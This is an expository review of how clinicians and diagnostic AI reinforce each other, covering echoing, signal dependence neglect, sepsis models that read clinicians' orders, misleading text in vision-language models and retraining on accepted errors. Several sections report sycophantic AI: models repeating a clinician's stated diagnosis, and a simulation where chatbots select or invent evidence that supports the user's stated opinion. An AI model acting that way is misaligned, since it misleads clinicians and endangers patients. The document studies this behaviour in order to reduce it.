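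The two causes can also occur together. In the hardest case that Lopez and colleagues replayed, GPT-4o's success fell from 90% to 2.2%. If echoing caused the whole fall, e was about 0.98 in that case, and it was zero in three of the other four. The experiment counted any mention of the diagnosis in a list as a success, so it matches the calculation only loosely. Still, it shows that the AI's agreement can be worthless in some cases even when the average e is much lower.

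### Do clinicians allow for shared information?

Agarwal and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether clinicians treat an AI's opinion as independent. Their radiologists and AI looked at the same chest X-rays, so a faint shadow that misled one could mislead the other. The radiologists' unaided estimates showed this overlap, because even among cases with the same correct answer, they gave higher probabilities when the AI did.

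Agarwal and colleagues use the term "signal dependence neglect" for updating on the AI's estimate without allowing for this overlap. It can lead a radiologist to revise her own estimate in the wrong direction. For example, if 20% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist might see a shadow and put the probability at 70%, while the AI estimates 40%. Taken alone, the AI's estimate is evidence for the abnormality because it is above the 20% average, so a radiologist who treats it as independent becomes more confident. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and is lower than hers, which should make her less confident.

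The researchers fitted three models of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. The model in which they ignored the overlap between those opinions fitted much better than the two in which they allowed for it, with a misfit score of 3.25 against 32.22 and 29.27. It was also the only one that reproduced the harm the AI did when its estimates were uncertain.

In 22.5% of assessments, ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. In those cases, the AI increased the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 25.1% where ignoring the overlap would move the estimate in the right direction without overshooting, the distance fell by 0.095. The instructions had told the radiologists that the algorithm used only the X-ray, so they had the information they needed to recognize the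 overlap.

The AI never saw the radiologists' opinions, so it could not have deferred to them. Its readings and theirs were dependent because both came from the same X-ray. Nobody has run the same analysis with an AI that echoes the clinician's opinion. But clinicians who overlook the fact that the AI read the same X-ray seem unlikely to allow for the influence of a sentence they typed into its prompt.

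The radiologists underweighted the AI, which counteracts the loop. In the best-fitting description, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own opinion a weight of 0.88, where an ideal reasoner would give each a weight of 1. The weights are exponents on the odds. A clinician who used them in the worked example would turn her own odds of 3 into 3^0.88, or 2.63, and the factor of 20 into 20^0.26, or 2.18. After the AI agreed, she would be 85.1% confident, close to the 83.9% that is justified when the AI echoes half the time.

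She reaches that level of confidence by luck. When the AI disagrees, her confidence should fall to 38.5%, but with these weights it stays at 63.6%. General distrust of AI therefore offers some protection from false confirmation, but it also leads doctors to give too little weight to an echoing AI's disagreement, which is still a useful warning. The weights come from radiologists reading probabilities, and doctors chatting with a language model may use very different ones.

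### What another round adds

If a doctor replies to a language model and asks again, and the AI only repeats its answer, the second agreement contains no new information. If she counts it as another independent opinion, she multiplies her odds by 20 again, to 1,200 to 1, and becomes 99.9% sure. Her justified confidence at e = 0.5 is still 83.9%.

In a longer conversation, the AI brings up new evidence each time, and the doctor's growing confidence can affect which evidence it chooses. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a formal model of a perfectly rational user. She starts undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each claim with probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, each pointing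 to the truth with probability 3/5, and reports one. She then updates her belief by the rules of probability.

An impartial chatbot picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic reply gives whatever would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies and simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

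This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It became significantly more common when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and it happened in half of the conversations when all of them were. The chatbot was not trying to persuade her of anything false, but an early run of misleading replies made her more likely to state the false opinion, which brought more support for it. Each reply changed her odds by a factor of only 1.5, so she needed 12 more replies for the false claim than against it to become 99% sure. A control chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, misled her less often.

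Restricting the chatbot to true evidence reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still select which evidence to present. When the user states the false claim, an impartial chatbot presents evidence for it 40% of the time. A truthful but sycophantic chatbot can do so whenever at least one of its two pieces of evidence supports the claim, which happens 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of the time. In the chest pain case, an AI could keep citing the raised clotting test and the shortness of breath, both real findings, and omit whatever pointed to the aorta.

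Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues told her everything about how the chatbot worked except how often it was sycophantic, which she had to infer from its replies. She became sure of the false claim much less often than a user without the warning. But sycophancy still misled her when 10% to 50% of the replies were sycophantic. Above that, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. A chatbot that told only selected truths misled her more than one that invented things, probably because selective truth is harder to detect.

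Doctors should be better protected than the simulated user because they have training, they can order a test whose result doesn't depend on the chatbot, and few will discuss one patient for 100 rounds. The simulation shows that the feedback can occur even when the user is rational, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in clinics. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found related behaviour in real conversations, where chatbots often rephrased and extended what users had said and sometimes dismissed evidence against it. Those logs came from general users and were selected to study a different problem.

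### Should agreement end the search?

Medical ethicists have been arguing since 2022 about what a physician should do when an AI agrees with her. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, proposed a "rule of disagreement". Under this rule, the physician in charge must ask another physician if an AI contradicts her diagnosis, but needs to do nothing more if it agrees.

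Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility. When two physicians disagree, each can give reasons, and the physician in charge can justify her final decision by answering her colleague's. She can't do this with an AI, they argue, because even an "explainable" system gives her only material to interpret, not reasons of its own. She therefore can't say why the AI is right if she follows it or wrong if she overrules it. A second human can give her the reasons the AI can't. When the AI agrees with her, there is no dispute to settle, and they consider her justified in keeping her diagnosis, whether or not it is correct.

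In the worked example, the rule does well with an independent AI. The hospital calls a second physician for 390 of 1,000 patients and leaves only 10 wrong diagnoses unreviewed. At e = 0.5, it calls one for 195 patients, so an administrator who looked only at the workload would think the rule had become twice as efficient. But the hospital now leaves 130 wrong diagnoses unreviewed.

Kempt and Nagel assumed that the physician diagnoses first and that the AI forms its own diagnosis from the same evidence. They warned against letting her adjust the AI until it gave results she found sensible, because its purpose was to check her diagnosis, not just confirm it. A language model that has been given her suspected diagnosis can end up just confirming it without any adjustment. So the rule is defensible under its own assumptions only if they include an AI that hasn't been given her opinion.

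Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, objected that agreement needs justification as much as disagreement does. Two physicians can reach the same diagnosis for different reasons or by coincidence, and they find this out only by discussing it. If an opaque AI can't explain its disagreement, it can't explain its agreement either. Jongsma and Sand concluded that the rule requiring a second human when clinician and AI disagree would, if applied consistently, also require one when they agree. Diagnosis would then take longer than it did without AI, which they saw as a possible reason to reject the rule.

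The strength of their objection depends on e. If the AI is independent (e = 0), a hospital would have to review 610 agreements to find 10 wrong diagnoses, or 61 reviews for each. Few hospitals could justify that when reviewing disagreements finds one every 1.6 reviews. At e = 0.5, 130 of the 805 agreements are wrong, about one in six. At e = 1, one agreement in four is wrong, the same rate as if the hospital had no AI and reviewed everyone. The symmetry Jongsma and Sand defend is therefore a poor guide to where reviewers should spend their time when the AI is independent, but it becomes a much better guide as e rises.

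Rosenbacke and colleagues argued that the debate depends on how common false confirmation is. They multiplied the physician's error rate by the AI's for a range of accuracies and concluded that false confirmations would plausibly make up 5% to 30% of joint decisions. They called the rule of disagreement clinically hazardous, except where the AI is so accurate that few errors can coincide. The full paper, reprinted in Rosenbacke's thesis, sets that threshold at an AI accuracy above 95%, where false confirmations would stay below 3%.

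Their method counts every case in which both are wrong, which is correct for yes-or-no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. With the accuracies in the worked example, both are wrong in 0.25 × 0.20, or 5%, of cases. Agreement is also weaker evidence when there are only two possible answers. An independent AI's agreement then multiplies the clinician's odds of being right by 4 instead of 20, which justifies 92.3% confidence.

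But multiplying the error rates assumes the AI never echoes the clinician, and echoing makes their argument stronger. If the AI echoes half the time (e = 0.5), the share of false confirmations on yes-or-no questions triples from 5% to 15%. Their exception for very accurate AI also no longer holds, because accuracy helps little when the AI doesn't use its own judgement. Raising the AI's accuracy to 99% would cut false confirmations to 0.25% if it were independent, but only to 12.6% if it echoed half the time.

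Rosenbacke and colleagues thought it impractical to involve a second human for every patient. They proposed that physicians decide before consulting the AI, see reminders that they and the AI can agree and both be wrong, and compare the AI's explanation with their own reasons. Whether or not the AI agreed with them, physicians would call a colleague depending on the uncertainty, the stakes and the patient's wishes.

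That last proposal fits the calculation best because it aims reviews at the agreements that are more likely to be false. It works only if the physician judges her uncertainty before she sees the AI's answer. If she waits, the agreement may have moved her from 75% to 98.4%, and the case will no longer seem uncertain. The reminders could correct this excess confidence, but they can't restore the missing challenges. A physician who knows that the AI echoes half the time will be properly cautious about all 805 agreements, but she won't know which 130 are wrong.

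Some ethicists argue that the physician should adopt the AI's answer whenever the two disagree, because the AI is at least as well informed. If the AI judges independently, this policy makes her as accurate as the AI, at 80%. If it repeats her answer half the time, she reaches only 77.5%, because it leaves uncorrected half of the mistakes it would otherwise have caught.

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) criticise this policy, the rule of disagreement and the view that clinicians should overrule the AI. They accept that each can be right in some situations, but think the debate has treated disagreement too much as a problem to remove. Both sides may be wrong, or both partly right, and disagreement can be valuable because it reveals uncertainty. The calculation supports their view for diagnosis, since when an AI echoes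 the clinician, only its disagreements keep their value as evidence.

In their own example, which is about treatment, a 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung has a history of bleeding. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Guidelines allow either choice, and the patient is worried about bleeding. The calculation can't settle this case because it assumes that exactly one answer is correct. But if the AI had read the physician's plan and endorsed it, it would still have done harm by hiding from her and the patient that there was a choice to discuss.

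## Can the loop form without a conversation?

A clinician's opinion can reach an AI through the tests she orders, the notes she writes and the diagnoses she records, even if she never asks the AI anything. Hospital data and experiments show that orders and notes affect what AI systems produce. The evidence that recorded diagnoses pass errors on to the next version of a system comes mostly from simulations. All this evidence is mostly about the AI's half of the loop, because researchers have rarely checked whether the AI's output then makes the clinician more confident.

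### Orders and treatments as inputs

Suppose the hospital in the chest pain case also runs a program that estimates each patient's risk of pulmonary embolism from their record. When the doctor orders the clotting test and the lung scan, the estimate rises, because past patients with those orders had embolisms more often. She takes the higher score as support for her suspicion, but the only new information in the record was that suspicion.

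Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, call this looking over the clinician's shoulder. They distinguish a non-routine test order, which reflects a clinician's decision, from the result, which reflects the patient's condition. Even the timing of a test can reveal a clinician's concern. They cite a finding that patients whose white blood cell counts were normal but taken at unusual times were less likely to survive three years than patients with abnormal counts.

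Researchers trained neural networks on billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals to see how much a model could predict from clinicians' actions. The bills listed what staff had done on the first day, such as a heart enzyme test or a chest X-ray, but not the results. The networks also received demographic and admission details. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who has the outcome than to a random patient who doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5.

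The networks scored 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. Published models with access to full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results, had scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.77. This doesn't prove that the full-record models relied on clinicians' actions, since two models can reach similar scores from different evidence. The full-record models also came from only two hospitals, and demographic and admission details alone provided much of the networks' accuracy. But when a model with full records barely outperforms one with only billing data, its scores don't show that it can give clinicians much information beyond what they already suspect.

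Such a model can also bring a clinician back to a suspicion she has dropped. In an example from Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues, a clinician orders a test for a dangerous condition, the result is normal, and she rules the condition out. The model still reports a high risk because she ordered the test, and she may start investigating again.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, looked for this problem in the widely used Epic sepsis model. The model estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, every 20 minutes, and its inputs include antibiotics. The study covered 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal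 criteria. The researchers therefore scored the model at three cut-offs and compared it with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no orders.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis | AUROC of model without orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% | – |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% | 0.60 |
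| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% | 0.51 |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than flagging patients at random, which would have been right about 5% of the time, the share of all stays that involved sepsis.

Orders don't explain the whole drop. Earlier in a stay, patients are often less ill and their records contain less data, which makes prediction harder for any model. The model without orders lost 0.09 between the last two rows and Epic's lost 0.15, so dependence on clinicians' actions may account for only about 0.06. Epic's spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and reported benefits for patients. That could be true even if the model mostly detects clinicians' suspicions, because an alert can make colleagues aware of one doctor's worry, though it would still be poor confirmation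 for the doctor who first had that worry.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 across four US health systems. But *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the inputs still include medications and procedures. A high AUROC therefore doesn't show that the model recognizes sepsis before clinicians do. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately.

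Stopping the count when sepsis formally begins may be too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions drawn from eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a common definition of sepsis. A model scored "before onset" could therefore have drawn on hours of clinicians' orders. To settle the question for the second version, an evaluator would need its AUROC on predictions made before the first such order.

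The definition of sepsis can also depend on the clinician's opinion. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which found that the model's first version gave emergency physicians a median lead time of zero minutes, counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a blood culture and an antibiotic. If the physician and the model both missed a case and nobody ordered the culture and antibiotic, the evaluation would count the model as correct.

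An evaluator can detect this route by discarding predictions made after the first relevant order, as Kamran and colleagues did. This cut-off is imperfect because a worried clinician may ask for more frequent vital signs before she orders anything else. A more direct test would be to copy the record, add an order with no result, and rerun the model. If the score rises, the model is responding to the clinician's decision.

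### Referral questions and copied notes

An opinion can spread further through notes than through orders. If a triage nurse writes "probable embolism," a model summarizes the nurse's note, and the doctor copies that summary into her own note, the next model will read three mentions of embolism that all come from the nurse's first impression. No published experiment appears to have followed a working diagnosis through such a chain. The closest evidence comes from experiments on vision-language models, which read both images and text. Researchers keep the image fixed and change the text.

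In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) asked ten such models to choose one of 12 labels for each of 240 chest X-rays. They then added the reason for the scan, an earlier report or a draft note on the current X-ray. Each text had an accurate version and one rewritten to suggest a plausible but wrong finding. With the X-ray alone, the models' average accuracy was 23.7%. The table shows how the text changed that average.

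| Text added to the X-ray | Accuracy with accurate text (%) | Accuracy with misleading text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the scan | 29.9 | 18.2 |
| Earlier report | 33.2 | 13.3 |
| Draft note on the current X-ray | 66.2 | 9.3 |

The draft note had the most influence in both directions. Its accurate version came from the radiologist's final report, so the models could score well by copying it. When a hospital gives a model a colleague's draft, a correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model has read the X-ray.

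Lee and colleagues also looked only at the X-rays that each model had labelled correctly without text. When misleading text was added, the models changed an average of 45.6% to 78.1% of those answers, depending on the type of text. The models were so weak at the task that some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which almost any change to the prompt might have altered. But 74.6% of the switches went to the finding that the text suggested, compared with about 9% if the models had been choosing at random among the 11 wrong labels.

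Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) tested a starker conflict in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*. They asked eight models whether each of 1,000 chest X-rays was normal or abnormal, then replaced the accompanying text with text from a patient with the opposite label. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 18%. When they kept the original text and replaced the X-ray instead, GPT-5 still gave the original patient's answer 82% of the time. Telling the models to prioritise the image made no meaningful difference.

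Some preference for the text is reasonable. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text alone and 67% from the image alone. If those errors were independent, the text would be right in about 71% of ordinary conflicts with the image. But a model that ignored the X-ray would score about 17% with the mismatched text, and GPT-5 scored 18%, so it made almost no use of the image. The experiment may overstate the effect of a short referral question, because the text may have included the radiologist's findings. The paper describes it in some places as clinical history and in others as a report of those findings.

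Irrelevant text reduced the models' accuracy less. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented old reports, mostly about other parts of the body, such as a knee or a wrist. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84%, but that of LLaVA 1.5, an older open model, fell from 79% to 66%. Strong models can apparently ignore irrelevant text while still following text that gives a wrong answer to the question.

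A true fact in the history can also mislead. In *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, models almost always ranked fracture or another injury first in four bone tumour cases that mentioned trauma. One patient, a 15-year-old, had a mass about 13 centimetres long on his MRI. The tumour had caused a fracture, so the models were partly right, but a doctor who suspected only an injury would have found support in their answers for looking no further.

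Newer models still don't rely fully on the image. In *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They used software to erase a lesion from each of 219 images, then asked the models a question that named the lesion, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" The models still reported the lesion on 41% to 62% of the images. Imperfect erasure doesn't seem to explain this, because the average was 43% on the 20 erasures that specialists accepted.

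The wording of the question may explain only part of the result. The models gave a false report 9% to 31% of the time when asked the same kind of question about images that had never contained a lesion. Where a lesion had been erased, they may have been responding to other signs of disease nearby. Gurram and colleagues therefore show that an answer can persist without the visible lesion, but not that a clinician's suspicion caused it.

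An evaluator can test whether a stated diagnosis influences the model by running it with and without that diagnosis, as Lopez and colleagues did with the clinician's list. Replacing the diagnosis with a different one shows whether the answer changes to match. For a summarising model, the evaluator would remove "embolism" from the triage note and check whether it also disappears from the summary. She also has to search the rest of the record, since a copied note or a prescription for a blood thinner may reveal the same opinion.

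Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, suggest separating text by when it was written as a further check. They trained models to predict five findings in chest X-ray examinations. Using the reason for the scan, written before anyone read the images, the models achieved an AUROC of 0.749, compared with 0.694 using two images. Using the radiologist's report, they achieved 0.979, but the researchers had taken the correct answers from that report. The image score may also be low because the network that processed the X-rays had been trained on everyday photographs.

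Even the result for the reason for the scan is hard to interpret. Radiologists normally read that reason before writing the report, so the referring doctor's suspicion may have influenced what they reported. Her opinion would then be in both the model's input and the answer used to grade the model.

### When accepted errors become training labels

Training labels can pass on an AI's own errors as well as clinicians' habits. This happens when a deployed model gives a wrong diagnosis, a clinician accepts and records it, and nobody later corrects the record. The hospital then trains the next version on its records, where the mistake counts as a correct answer. The new version makes the same mistake on similar patients, and the next clinician sees an AI whose diagnoses match the hospital's past ones.

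Suppose clinicians working alone misdiagnose 20 of every 100 patients of some difficult type, a model trained on confirmed diagnoses misdiagnoses 10, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the clinician switches to the model's answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. The clinician would have made two of the model's 10 errors anyway and accepts four more. The clinician also initially misdiagnoses 18 of the 90 patients the model gets right, and keeps the wrong diagnosis for nine of them. The record therefore contains 15 wrong diagnoses.

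If the next model reproduces the error rate of its labels, it gets 15 wrong, the one after that 17.5, and later versions approach 20, the clinicians' error rate. A model that started out worse than the clinicians would instead improve towards 20. The model's error rate will rise above the clinicians' if they accept its mistakes more readily than its corrections of their mistakes. If they accept half of its mistakes but only a quarter of its corrections, its error rate settles at about 27. It can also rise if the model exaggerates patterns in its labels, as the face-judging system in Glickman and Sharot's experiment did.

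George Adam and colleagues studied the problem in simulations. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (2024) cites two of their papers, *Hidden risks of machine learning applied to healthcare* (2020) and *Error amplification when updating deployed machine learning models* (2022). The 2020 paper covers how feedback between models and future data makes the models worse.

*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) shows, in a simulation outside medicine, why a hospital that tracks only overall accuracy might not notice the loop. The simulation repeatedly retrained an image classifier on a growing mix of human labels and the classifier's own. Over 90 rounds, the classifier became more biased towards the label "dog", and the bias grew faster when a larger share of the labels came from the classifier. Yet overall accuracy rose by 2.4% when half of the added labels came from the classifier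 and by 1.6% when 80% did, because the training set had grown tenfold.

Retraining can also weaken a correct warning. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updating a model on such data may remove useful signals. Clinicians' trust in the model then makes later versions less likely to repeat the warning. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes the opposite case, in which a prognosis influences treatment in a way that makes the predicted outcome happen.

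No hospital appears to have published a case in which clinicians accepted an AI's diagnostic errors and a retrained version then repeated them, but the conditions for one exist. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes a platform where radiologists label new scans and touch up outlines, and developers use the corrected cases to retrain the model almost immediately. The guide discourages retraining without human oversight, but a radiologist who corrects the model's outline may leave errors she would not have made on an unmarked image.

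The second version of the Epic sepsis model may be another example, because it learns from each hospital's own records. If a hospital used the first version, some of those records may show cultures and antibiotics that doctors ordered because of that version's alerts. Nobody has shown that this affected the second version's predictions.

To detect feedback through retraining, an evaluator needs diagnoses that the AI could not have influenced. *Medical machine learning operations* suggests having people annotate a small random sample of cases. They would have to work without seeing the model's output, or the sample would contain the errors it was meant to reveal. In the worked example, checking the first model against the hospital's records would count six of its 10 mistakes as correct.

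The evaluator could also test every version of the model on the same old cases, with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy or follow-up, and count each type of error separately. A rise in one type after retraining could come from feedback or from another cause, such as a change in the patients the hospital treats. To tell which, she could train two versions on the same number of similar cases, one with labels from clinicians who had seen the AI's output and one with labels from clinicians who had not. If only the first repeats the old model's mistakes, the likely cause is that clinicians accepted them.

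## Does an independent first read break the loop?

An independent first read by the clinician breaks only half of the loop. It keeps the AI's diagnosis from shaping hers, but if she then tells the AI her diagnosis, the AI can still repeat it back to her. The two diagnoses are independent only if the clinician and the AI each make one before seeing the other's.

| Workflow | What happens | Whose first opinion is independent |
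|---|---|---|
| AI-first | The clinician reads the AI's answer, then makes a diagnosis. | The AI's only |
| Clinician-first, opinion passed to the AI | The clinician records a diagnosis and includes it in the prompt. | The clinician's only |
| Clinician-first, opinion withheld | The clinician records a diagnosis, gives the AI only the patient's findings, then reads its answer. | Both |
| Parallel | The clinician and the AI each record a diagnosis unseen, and someone compares the two. | Both |

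### Keeping the clinician's opinion from the AI

In the chest pain case, the doctor could write down "embolism" before opening the model, but if she then pasted in her notes, the model could still repeat her diagnosis. A tool's design can encourage this mistake. One prompt that Lopez and colleagues print instructs the model to ask whether the clinician would like to paste in her assessment "before I begin my independent analysis". If she accepts, she may get her own opinion back. If she has already written down her diagnosis and declines, she gets a second opinion, because the model analyses the case before inviting her to share her reasoning.

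An AI-first workflow has the opposite weakness. The model can't repeat a diagnosis the doctor hasn't made yet, but the doctor may adopt the model's. A colleague who later reads that the doctor and the AI agreed shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

A doctor can reveal her opinion to a language model even if she never types the word "embolism". She chooses which findings to enter, and if she suspects a clot, she may mention the patient's recent long flight but forget to say that the pain spread to his back. Scan orders and copied notes in the hospital's record may also reveal her suspicion.

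The AI's answer also stops being independent once the doctor replies, because the AI may then change it to agree with her. A hospital that wants to compare two independent opinions therefore has to save the AI's first answer as well as the doctor's.

The two workflows that protect both opinions differ in who settles a disagreement. If the doctor reads the AI's answer herself, she decides whether to change her mind. In a parallel workflow, someone else can compare the answers, so a disagreement can reach a third person even when the doctor is sure she is right.

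### Radiologists who committed first

The most detailed experiment on the order in which clinicians and AI give their opinions comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, to read 40 X-rays of dogs and mark each of 33 possible findings as present or absent. Eleven saw the AI's results alongside the image. The other eight gave provisional answers before seeing the AI's results, and could then revise them. The AI used only the image, so no clinician's opinion could influence its results.

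The AI gave every finding a confidence score and flagged those that scored at least 60%. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start marked 71% of the flagged findings as present, compared with 65% among those who committed to their own reading first. With so few radiologists, that gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Across all findings, flagged or not, final answers matched the AI's 91% of the time in the first group and 89% in the second.

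Findings close to the 60% cut-off give a better test. A finding with a score of 62% should be only slightly more likely to be real than one with 58%, but only the first gets a flag. Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once marked 48% of the findings just above the cut-off and 20% of those just below it, a jump of 28 percentage points. Those who had committed to their own answers first marked 40% and 25%, a jump of 15 points. Since this second group hardly ever revised its answers, most of its jump must come from differences between the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a rough estimate of how much seeing the flags at once influenced the radiologists.

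The flags had almost no effect on findings that needed urgent care, where the two groups marked 67% and 65% of flagged findings as present. For less urgent findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that radiologists put more effort into the urgent ones.

After committing to their answers, the radiologists made little use of the AI. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5% of the answers where they and the AI had disagreed. In 47 of these changes, they added a finding the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one it had not flagged.

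### Why resisting wrong advice meant ignoring right advice

This stubbornness helped when the AI was wrong but hurt when it was right. Fogliato and colleagues compared the groups on the findings radiologists were most likely to agree about, where the correct answers were most reliable. When the AI was wrong, radiologists who had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94% of the time, compared with 96% for the others.

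A radiologist who disagrees with the AI doesn't know which of them has made the mistake. If she keeps her answer 95% of the time, she rejects most of the AI's errors and most of its corrections too. To benefit from committing first, she would have to revise selectively, when the AI was probably right. The researchers found no sign that radiologists revised more often on difficult or urgent findings.

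The AI assessed 94% of all findings correctly, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its results at once and 90% for those who committed to an answer first. At these rates, for every 1,000 findings, radiologists who committed first would get about two more right among the 60 the AI got wrong, but about 19 fewer right among the 940 it got right. Committing first would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than a third of the time. The differences between the groups are small enough to be due to chance, but they show how protecting against bad advice can lower overall accuracy when most advice is good.

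Committing first also made radiologists less likely to consult a colleague when they disagreed with the AI. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, they said they would seek a second opinion 6% of the time after committing first, and 11% of the time if they had seen the AI's results from the start. For urgent findings, the figures were 9% and 22%. This wastes part of the value of an independent second opinion.

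When the radiologist and the AI both marked a finding, the pattern reversed. Radiologists who had committed to a read first wanted a second opinion 3% of the time, compared with 1% for the others. The higher rate could help catch false confirmations, but both rates are very low, and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

The extra step did not slow radiologists down. Median times per image in the two groups were 139 and 152 seconds, and the averages were 189 and 191. But radiologists who committed to their own read first rated the AI lower for speed (2.5 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale) and found it useful for fewer images (17% versus 36%). Clinicians who find a tool this unhelpful may stop using it.

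The experiment was artificial. The radiologists had one image per dog and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. The researchers had also chosen difficult images, on which radiologists often disagreed. Only eight of the radiologists committed to an answer before seeing the AI's.

### Does committing first always entrench an opinion?

Primary care physicians were much more willing to change their minds in the skin disease experiment by Xu and colleagues, which randomly assigned participants to diagnose before or after seeing the AI's suggestions. Physicians who diagnosed first improved their accuracy by about 23 percentage points after seeing the suggestions. They ended up about as accurate as those who had seen them from the start, with a difference of 2.0 points (95% confidence interval −9.1 to 5.0).

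The physicians may have been more flexible than the veterinary radiologists because they had less reason to trust their first answers. They had done badly at the task when working alone, and many probably knew they were guessing, whereas the radiologists were specialists doing their usual work. If that explains the difference, committing to an answer first will entrench opinions most among confident clinicians, including those who are wrong.

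Xu and colleagues also tested whether people could recover an independent view after seeing the AI's. Participants in the AI-first group answered with the suggestions visible, then reviewed each case with them hidden. The physicians' accuracy barely changed, so hiding the suggestions after they had read them did not produce an independent read.

The same experiment gives some evidence that the AI-first order makes physicians more deferential, but the evidence is weaker than some accounts suggest. Among physicians who saw a language model's explanations, the share who were deferential (right only when the AI was) was 19.0 percentage points higher in the AI-first group. After adjustment for factors such as age and experience, the difference was 12.1 points, with a confidence interval from −4.4 to 28.6, so the difference could be due to chance. Among physicians who saw only the AI's prediction,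 the order made almost no difference.

Among lay people, the share of deferential participants was also higher in the AI-first group, by 8.4 percentage points on average, but again the difference was not significant after adjustment. The measure is also unstable, because each participant saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong, and anyone who answered even one of them correctly was not counted as deferential. In Columbia DBMI's account of the published paper, Xu describes "particularly strong deference" among physicians who saw the explanations first, which the preprint's figures suggest but do not establish.

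Earlier experiments with lay participants also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe one in which committing to an answer first slightly improved predictions, one in which it made no detectable difference, and one in which it reduced reliance on wrong advice. The trial by Everett and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because the physicians in its clinician-first group had passed their answers to the model.

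### Software for a second look

Radiologists have long used some software only after reading the image unaided. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* notes that many approved AI products still work this way. Newer tools often show their results during the reading. In September 2023, for example, the FDA cleared "concurrent read" software that marks dark areas around the roots of teeth, a possible sign of infection, according to Innolitics' listing of the clearance.

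The European guide *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* reports that most commercial algorithms have been validated for one of these two uses. A third arrangement, in which the radiologist checks only what the AI has marked, was not licensed for clinical use when the guide was published. The software doesn't always determine the order. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a 2026 review of lung nodule detection software, lists one program that radiologists can use during or after their own reading.

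The FDA suggests that radiologists can test second-reader software in a single session by interpreting each image without the software's marks and then looking again with them. For concurrent software, it suggests separate sessions for reading with and without the marks. The single-session test shows how much radiologists improve on their first read after seeing the marks, but some of that improvement may come from looking twice. The FDA also accepts double reading by two clinicians as a comparison for second-reader software, which would show whether the software helps more than a second clinician would.

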